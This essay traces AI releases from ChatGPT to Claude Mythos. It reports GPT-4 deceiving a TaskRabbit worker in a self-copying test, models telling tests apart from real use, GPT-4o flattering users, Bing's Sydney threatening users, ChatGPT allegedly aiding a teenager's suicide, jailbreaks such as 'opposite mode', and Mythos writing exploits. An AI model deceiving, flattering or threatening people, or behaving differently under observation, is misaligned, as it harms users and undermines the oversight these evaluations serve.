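Alexander saw two deeper problems. The first was that raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and when these aims conflict, training against one fault can produce another. For example, a model punished for saying "I don't know" will make something up. The second problem would come later, because learning from failure stops working once a single failure would be a disaster, or once a model is clever enough to behave well while its developer is watching. His objection is therefore to extending OpenAI's case for ChatGPT to stronger systems, and it doesn't refute the case for ChatGPT itself. Bengio and colleagues report that models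 increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which suggests that he was right to raise the objection.

### Anthropic keeps Claude back

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in a podcast in February 2026 that the company was worried a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to NDTV. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when people could already use a comparable product. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei believes his company lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

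Amodei was speaking more than three years later, about a decision that makes his company look good. But Anthropic had given much the same explanation in March 2023, and the arms race he predicted did begin as soon as somebody released a popular chatbot.

Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race and may have helped to start it. The Atlantic reported that in the autumn of 2022 OpenAI's staff heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that this encouraged OpenAI to launch first. If so, OpenAI reacted to a product that Anthropic had decided not to sell. Rivals cannot tell a company that is secretly holding a model back from one that is about to release it. Announcing the decision might have reassured OpenAI, but it would also have revealed to everyone that such a chatbot was possible.

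### Costly signals

Toner returned to these two decisions in October 2023, while she was still a director of OpenAI. *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, asks how governments can tell whether a company or another state means what it says about AI. Anyone can claim to be careful, so the brief looks for "costly signals", statements or actions that the sender will pay for if it does not keep its word. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

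- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building expensive facilities for testing.
- **Instalment costs:** accepting a price that falls due later, such as years of inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start but recovering the money over time if one behaves as promised, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

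A little algebra shows when such a signal is informative. Let C be what a company loses by delaying a product, R what it gains from looking responsible, and V the value it places on safety for its own sake. A careful company delays if R + V is greater than C. A careless one, for which V is zero, delays only if R is greater than C. The delay therefore tells the two apart only when

R < C < R + V

If the delay is cheap, careless companies will imitate it. If it is too expensive, even careful ones will not pay.

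Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought Anthropic's delay had made its commitment to safety more credible. They counted the delay as an instalment cost because the company gave up future revenue. OpenAI had also signalled a commitment to safety by publishing a long system card on the risks of GPT-4, but the three writers judged that the card had largely failed to convince people. The launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, they argued, overshadowed it and appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting" at other companies.

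The comparison is a little hard on OpenAI and a little kind to Anthropic. A company's decision should be judged by what it expected to give up, and in 2022 nobody knew how much a chatbot was worth. OpenAI's staff had bet on 100,000 users at most. Anthropic, which feared an arms race, presumably expected more, but it cannot have known that it was giving up a market of hundreds of millions. The delay was also a weak signal to people outside the industry, since few of them had heard of Claude in 2022. It is decent evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed that year, but weaker evidence of what they would do with billions in revenue at stake.

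Altman objected to the brief mainly because of who had written it. In an email that the New York Times saw, he told Toner that she had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, as Futurism reports. A chief executive can reasonably expect a director to raise such a complaint in private first. But in the email, as reported, Altman did not dispute that ChatGPT's launch made other companies hurry. By the brief's logic, letting a director criticise the company in public would itself have been a costly signal.

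Toner has said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed from the board. Fortune (2024) asked OpenAI about her allegations and got no reply. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour, but he returned within days and Toner left the board.

### The flood that did not come

Of the harms predicted in December 2022, mass disinformation has materialized least. More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and researchers who looked for the effects of AI found few. Meta reported that AI-made content amounted to less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms around the major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political deepfakes from that year. They found no intent to deceive in about half, and thought the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply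 without AI. In May 2024 OpenAI named five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models, and said that the models had not meaningfully increased any campaign's audience.

All three sources have limits. Meta and OpenAI were reporting on their own services, and fact-checkers cannot reliably recognise machine-written text. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's. Still, Marcus had predicted a tidal wave, and an effect that large should be noticeable even to non-specialists.

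Marcus's argument seems to have gone wrong over costs. He was right that language models would bring the cost of producing false text close to zero, but for most propagandists that was not the main expense. In an invented example, a campaign that spends $1 million a month, with $200,000 going to writing and the rest to accounts, advertising and attention, would save 20% if a model wrote its text perfectly for free.

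Marcus's prediction about Stack Overflow was more accurate, though he had expected bad answers to drive programmers away. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that activity on the site fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with similar sites that the chatbot affected less. The quality of posts did not noticeably change. Programmers had started asking ChatGPT instead because it was more convenient, so they shared less knowledge publicly. OpenAI could not have found this harm by looking at conversations that went badly, because most of the conversations that caused it went well.

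Marcus also predicted in *WIRED* at the end of December 2022 that 2023 might well bring the first death by chatbot. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking about climate change with a chatbot on the app Chai.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they told it, including foolish business plans and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

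The learning process itself caused the model to flatter users. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and OpenAI had begun to use these votes as an additional reward in training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened another one that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the flattering new version. The automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among those it used to approve a release, and it trusted the test and trial results over the testers. It later admitted that this was the wrong call.

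The episode is both the best example in favor of iterative deployment and the most awkward counterexample to it. OpenAI discovered a fault through use and removed it within days from a service with about 500 million weekly users. But the theory assumes that harm is visible, and that assumption failed in a way OpenAI had not anticipated in its texts of 2022 and 2023. Users liked the harmful version, so the feedback that was supposed to reveal the fault made it look like an improvement. OpenAI corrected the mistake because outsiders complained on social media, and it might not have removed a model that flattered users more subtly.

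Researchers had warned of this problem before ChatGPT's release. Thoppilan and colleagues at Google had said their tests could not measure growing dependence on a chatbot, and Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had listed misplaced trust among the risks of language models. In May 2025, two and a half years after the launch, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The release had confirmed the earlier warnings and shown the scale of the problem.

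Withdrawing a model also proved harder than withdrawing an update. OpenAI was technically able to do it at any time, but some of the users it wanted to protect objected. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

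### Suicidal users and the lawsuits

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often its users were in serious distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of them had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users a week, that is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

A further 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

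These numbers do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Many people think about suicide, and some of them will mention it to ChatGPT. In an American government survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Whether ChatGPT causes harm depends on how it responds and whether people would have fared better without it. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI found that its latest model behaved as intended in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because the company chose hard cases, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 9%, but even a 1% rate would affect 12,000 people a week.

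Some evidence suggests that chatbots can also help. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. This evidence is weak because the students chose to use the app and were describing themselves, but OpenAI's figures are weak evidence too. Nobody knows whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides.

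In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, helped him plan his death and offered to write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company did nothing. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In November, it responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

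If the Raines are right about the flags, OpenAI had built a system that could detect the danger but had not connected it to anything that would help. Adam died two weeks before the flattering update, so withdrawing that update returned users to much the same model that the Raines blame. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Testers mostly hold short conversations, so they may miss failures that emerge when a lonely teenager talks to the model for months.

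Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025. Four concern suicides, and in three the plaintiffs say ChatGPT drove them into delusions or other mental crises. No court had found OpenAI liable when Moen reviewed the records in 2026. The cases may never establish whether ChatGPT caused these deaths, because OpenAI can settle, as Google and Character Technologies did.

### What release taught, and who paid

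OpenAI was right that it could not have learned all this in a laboratory. Red teams in 2022 were looking for racism, malware and recipes for drugs, and would not have predicted that people would grieve for a discontinued model. Release also let journalists, parents, scientists and legislators argue about chatbots from experience, which they could not do with an unreleased model like Gopher.

OpenAI also learned to control ChatGPT better. Bengio and colleagues report that jailbreaking models has become harder in practice, although attacks still often succeed. Alexander had expected roughly this result, with most people "grudgingly" using the chatbot as its maker intends and a few obsessives still able to break it.

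These lessons mostly benefited people other than those who bore the burden of producing them. Before the launch, OpenAI needed labelled examples of abusive text to train a filter. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had read and sorted descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture for take-home pay of less than $2 an hour. Some of them described lasting distress. After the launch, users exposed the model's failures unpaid. The most serious alleged harms fell on a small number of isolated or mentally ill people and their families, while the benefits went to hundreds of millions of others and to OpenAI.

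OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", but it fell short of the standards that van de Poel and *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* set for experiments on society. OpenAI could stop at any time, as those standards require. It watched for jailbreaks and offensive text from the first week, but published no measurements of emotional dependence until March 2025, when it reported on studies with the MIT Media Lab. It published none of suicidal conversations until that October. Users had agreed to try an unfinished product, but few can have understood that they might become attached to it, and a 16-year-old is poorly placed to consent to that risk. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, 34 months after the launch and a month after the Raines had sued.

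## Bing Chat, GPT-4 and the calls for a halt

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also chose to learn by releasing its product. On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, it opened a limited preview of a new version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot running on OpenAI's technology.

The chatbot soon began arguing with users. Fortune (2023) reported that it insisted the year was 2022 and told people who corrected it to "change their attitude". In a two-hour conversation on 14 February, it told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose decided that it was "not ready for human contact". His column, reprinted in the Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), also mentions other testers whom the chatbot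 had threatened for trying to break its rules.

These outbursts probably did little direct harm. They mattered more as evidence that developers could not control their models well enough, since neither company had wanted the outbursts and Microsoft had apparently received a warning.

### An earlier complaint

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, posted some of its replies on Microsoft's support forum. When she said she might report its behaviour, it told her nobody would believe her and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023) notes in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Fortune could not confirm the replies were authentic, but that they resemble what Roose and others saw. One observer thought the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta had no idea what was going on.

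Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded to Roose's conversation by saying that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Gupta had reported the same kind of fault from outside the lab, through an official channel, eleven weeks before the preview opened. Microsoft said that Sydney had used earlier models and that the tests had informed its work on Bing, but it did not comment on her complaint. A company can learn from a release only if it reads users' reports and passes them to someone who can act on them, which seems not to have happened here.

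### Why long conversations went wrong

After a week, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the new Bing's AI-written answers a thumbs up. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* adds that conversations of 15 or more questions could go wrong because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

Both faults arise because a language model bases each word on all the text so far, which in a chat includes the developer's hidden instructions, the user's messages and the chatbot's own replies. Suppose the instructions take up 500 words and each exchange adds 200. After five exchanges the instructions are a third of the text, but after 50 they are less than 5%. These shares do not measure control, because a passage's influence does not depend only on its length, but they show how much other text can also affect the reply. The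 chatbot's replies also reinforce one another. An angry reply makes another more probable, because quarrels in the training data tend to continue.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, as it explained in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*. The limit of five helped only because the risk of a bad reply grows as a conversation goes on, and starting a new conversation resets it. If every exchange instead carried an independent 0.5% risk, 50 exchanges would carry a 22% risk, whether the user had them in one conversation or ten. The limit was therefore a sensible remedy for drift, but it could not stop a jailbreak that works in the first message.

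The restrictions also made the chatbot less useful. Microsoft cut conversations short and made the chatbot decline to discuss its feelings. Within weeks, the company raised the limit to six turns per conversation and planned further increases. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the complaint he heard most often about chatbots was that they were too boring. But the underlying problem remained after Sydney, and in 2025 OpenAI was still warning that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

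### Testing GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been running on a version of it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. Some members of the public were therefore using a version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the risks.

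More than 50 outside experts tested early versions, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, computer security, law and healthcare. They found that:

- GPT-4 could shorten research into dangerous weapons, in some cases by several hours, but its longer answers were often vague or wrong.
- It could explain flaws in short computer programs but was poor at exploiting them. Given background on a target, it could draft realistic phishing emails.
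- With added tools for searching and planning, it found purchasable substitutes for a leukaemia drug. The tester who ordered one had to give the supplier a laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home.
- It failed to copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The deception is striking, but it was one step in a larger task that the model failed.

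ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which improved on some of the weaknesses that had limited earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that no one could reliably judge the danger until ARC had the final version and could fine-tune it. The danger may well have been remote, but OpenAI released GPT-4 after a test that it considered incomplete.

OpenAI made GPT-4 much better at refusing harmful requests. During training, a copy of GPT-4 graded the model's answers against written rules, and OpenAI used the grades as an additional reward. The model earned the reward both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, because an early version had refused too often. On OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. It followed the company's policies on sensitive subjects, such as medical advice, 29%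 more often.

An 82% reduction leaves 18% of the failures, so the total number of failures would return to its earlier level if people made about 5.6 times as many forbidden requests (1/0.18). The figure also doesn't measure how well GPT-4 resists an attacker who tries one wording after another. OpenAI published two jailbreaks that still worked, one of which asked the model to answer in "opposite mode", and described its safeguards as "brittle in some cases".

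The system card also covers the risk that a release might make competitors hurry. OpenAI asked forecasters with good records how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted that a quieter launch or a further six months' delay would reduce it. OpenAI gave the risk as one reason for the six months it had already spent before the release, but it did not wait another six or explain why. The forecast may have been wrong, and OpenAI called the method experimental, but it was evidence that waiting would help with a danger the company said it took seriously.

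### The pause letter

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes a race to build systems that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asks for a public, verifiable pause by all the main companies, and for governments to impose one if the companies do not act quickly.

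The letter called for a pause in training, which would have left ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 in use. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirms that the pause did not cover systems already on the market. One argument for pausing training rather than release is that someone can leak a trained model, as had happened with LLaMA that same month, and a company that has paid to train one has a strong incentive to sell it.

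The institute wanted developers to build more powerful systems only once they were "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", with greater confidence required for systems with larger effects. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the six-month pause to write safety rules, with independent auditing, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

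That puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the letter did not say what would count as proof. It cited as precedent an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which limits the size of the risk but not the uncertainty about it. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in n answers, a developer needs about 3n test answers without a failure, or three million for a rate of one in a million. A laboratory could run such a test automatically, but a system that passed could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day in a service that gives a billion answers a day.

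More than 1,000 people signed the letter at first, and the total eventually reached 31,810. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began checking new signatures.

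### Three kinds of reply

Several leading developers rejected the pause. LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, argued against it together in an online discussion in April. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products, not research. Ng had written that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they did not understand. Altman agreed that safety needed more care but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

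LeCun's distinction between products and research is reasonable, but Bing's chatbot was a product, and no regulator had examined it before Microsoft offered it to the public. Others suspected that self-interest lay behind the letter. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis objected that a limit set at GPT-4 mainly affected OpenAI and gave its rivals time to catch up. Musk's case supports this suspicion, since he had registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. But his motives are not evidence of Bengio's, or of whether a pause was a good idea.

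The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the letter focused on the wrong harms. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for machine-written text, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted people from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They also thought such talk encouraged users to trust chatbots too much. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' output, and they wanted the people whom AI harms to have a say.

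Gebru and colleagues overstated slightly when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the current harms, because it mentioned propaganda and job losses and asked for liability rules. But they were right that its main demand would not have helped people harmed by existing systems. Mitchell also raised a practical objection, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute made this less clear by referring to "larger" models in its answers to questions, when OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

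Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME, he predicted that if anyone built an AI much more intelligent than humans under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. If he is right about the danger, a six-month pause would be pointless, since nobody expected to solve the problem in that time. But his premise is far stronger than the letter's, and the evidence from 2023 did little to establish it, since GPT-4 could not even copy itself to another server.

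Bernoff called the letter "purely symbolic", because nobody could enforce it and countries would not agree on rules for perhaps a decade.

### What the companies did next

No major laboratory announced a pause. On 4 May Microsoft opened Bing's chatbot to more people, and Microsoft (2023) said real-world testing had made the expansion possible. That month Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced xAI in July.

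No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, but not because the campaign had succeeded. Google was training one during those months, and OpenAI apparently had no plans to start training its next model so soon. OpenAI would therefore have given up little by promising to pause, and by the reasoning about costly signals in *Decoding Intentions*, such a promise would have been weak evidence of its intentions.

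Goudarzi (2023) reports that on 30 May Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not oblige anyone to act. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. That call has 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter, but the companies have continued to build stronger models.

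### Italy's order

On 30 March 2023, while people were still signing the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some users the titles of other users' conversations. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list its findings:

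- OpenAI had not informed people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

The finding about accuracy is closest to the argument against release. European law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and OpenAI had put plausible nonsense first in its own list of ChatGPT's faults.

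OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost immediately. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, although he believed OpenAI was following the law (The Decoder (2023)). After a video meeting with OpenAI, the Garante offered to suspend the order if the company met certain conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out these conditions and their deadlines.

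| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April, before ChatGPT could return | Explain its use of data for training and show users this notice; let users and non-users object; correct or erase false personal data; rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training on users' data; ask users their age |
| 15 May | Run an information campaign in the Italian media |
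| 31 May | Submit a plan for real age verification, to begin by 30 September, that would exclude children under 13 and older minors without parental consent |

The Garante had to adapt the law to the technology. It required OpenAI to correct false data about a person or, if that was technically impossible, to erase it. Erasure is hardly easier, since nobody can find and delete the particular weights that encode one person's name. In practice, a company can filter the name out of the answers.

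ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had added the notices, a form for objecting and a request for the user's date of birth. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI applied changes across Europe, so one national regulator had altered the service for many other countries. The age check was weak because a child could type a false date.

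### The fine and the court

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT's return, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis and had not been open enough about its use of data. It also found that the company had failed to report the data breach, verify users' ages or carry out the campaign required in 2023. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and appealed.

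The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with its main base in an EU country answers to that country's regulator for its cross-border activities. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. It registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach, and the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base in February 2024.

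The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements from before that date. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains why the judge disagreed. Guidance from the EU's data protection board requires a regulator to hand over any case it has not finally decided, and the Garante decided this one nine months too late. Also, if jurisdiction depended on whether an infringement had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before it could determine which regulator should handle the case.

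The questions about training data, accuracy and children therefore remain unanswered, and the Irish regulator is now responsible for them. Critics have long accused that regulator of slow enforcement against large technology companies (PPC Land, 2026). The court did not rule on OpenAI's reasons for choosing Ireland, but legal control over OpenAI was not very firm if the company could move its case to another country after the investigation had begun.

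### An appeal and an order

The Garante got a leading chatbot withdrawn within days, but the institute's open letter did not, despite its 31,810 signatures. Incentives partly explain the difference. A laboratory that paused alone would have fallen behind its rivals, and the institute could not make one company's pause depend on another's. OpenAI had to obey the Garante whatever its competitors did, and the same law applied to them. Google postponed Bard's launch in the EU that June after the Irish regulator complained that Google had given it too little information about privacy.

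The Garante also set conditions that a company could meet. An official can check whether a website has a form for objecting, but not whether a future model's effects will be positive. However, the Garante could enforce only existing law, and its order was mostly about privacy. None of its conditions would have stopped Bing from threatening users or made GPT-4 harder to jailbreak. The pause letter was about control, but it had no legal force.

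An order of this kind works only against hosted models. OpenAI could block Italian users from its own servers, but Meta could not have blocked the use of LLaMA copies already on people's computers. The American order of June 2026 would also depend on a developer's ability to block users from its servers.

The suspension was more effective than the fine. OpenAI met the conditions for restoring ChatGPT in Italy within a month. The information campaign was not due until after ChatGPT returned, and according to the Garante, OpenAI never carried it out as ordered. The Garante also wanted a parental consent system for teenagers to start by September 2023, but OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until two years later. A regulator that wants a safeguard would do better to require it before the service returns.

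## Claude Mythos and Fable: withheld, released, suspended, restored

In June 2026 an order from the American government led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model, for every customer worldwide for 19 days. Italy's regulator had blocked ChatGPT for longer in 2023, 29 days, but only in Italy. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the American order. Two months earlier it had refused to release a closely related model, Claude Mythos Preview, because that model was so good at breaking into computers.

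### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Some mistakes in software, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a program or take over the computer that runs it. Code that uses a vulnerability in this way is called an exploit. Few people can find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could do both, mostly without human help. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

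The model's skill at writing exploits was the bigger change. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's results on a set of Firefox flaws, all since repaired. The company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A working exploit is mainly useful to attackers, whereas a list of vulnerabilities is about as useful to the people who must fix them as it is to attackers.

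These abilities were the main reason for withholding the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic was also nervous about using Mythos Preview internally. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got access on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A day was not long enough to find every problem. Anthropic says it discovered some in its safety processes only after staff had begun using the model.

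In a footnote, Anthropic adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for assessing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic considered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' wishes, and AI that speeds up research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone.

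Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its rules required, which is to its credit. But the footnote also shows that its main safety policy did not cover the danger that mattered most that spring. Because no rule had required the company to withhold the model, there was also none for deciding when to release it.

### A head start for defenders

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

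Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and it wanted the defenders to repair as much as possible first. This is a better argument for delay than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019, because Anthropic named something useful that people could do with the time. The strength of the argument depends on how much the defenders repair.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone has checked it, written a fix and persuaded them to install it, and Anthropic acknowledged that these steps were now delaying the work.

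Publishing a patch is risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and each day 10% of those still exposed install the patch. An attacker who needs 30 days to write an exploit will find about 42,000 computers still exposed (0.9³⁰ is about 4%), while one who needs an hour will find nearly all of them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

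In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The delay still helped, since those 271 repairs made Firefox's users safer. But nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, which was too little time to repair the world's software.

Another doubt is whether attackers needed Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, raised the possibility that the real risks were already present. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, as saying that AI-written reports of security flaws had gone from worthless to good about a month earlier. Other models may have caught up, or some of the reports may have come from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had been using for several weeks.

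### Publicity, profit and the choice of partners

Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, and OpenAI had been accused of seeking attention this way with GPT-2. But he thought Anthropic's caution was warranted. He looked up the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old, and he noted that respected security experts had independently begun to warn of the danger. He was willing to wait while trusted teams got ahead of the problem.

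His check was possible because Anthropic's claims concerned flaws in specific programs, and the maintainers could see whether the flaws existed. In 2019, outsiders had no way to test OpenAI's fears about what people might do with GPT-2. Anthropic also reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

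Anthropic did get a great deal of attention, some of it unplanned. In March it accidentally made public a draft announcement that called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Fortune (2026) reported that shares in seven security companies then fell 5% to 11%, as investors worried that such models would reduce demand for the companies' products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among Glasswing's launch partners a few weeks later.

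The more serious complaint is that AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this role and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was vetting users for a less restricted version of its own GPT-5.5. Axios points out that selective access also lets the companies make money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic would charge Glasswing's members about five times what it charged for its Opus models.

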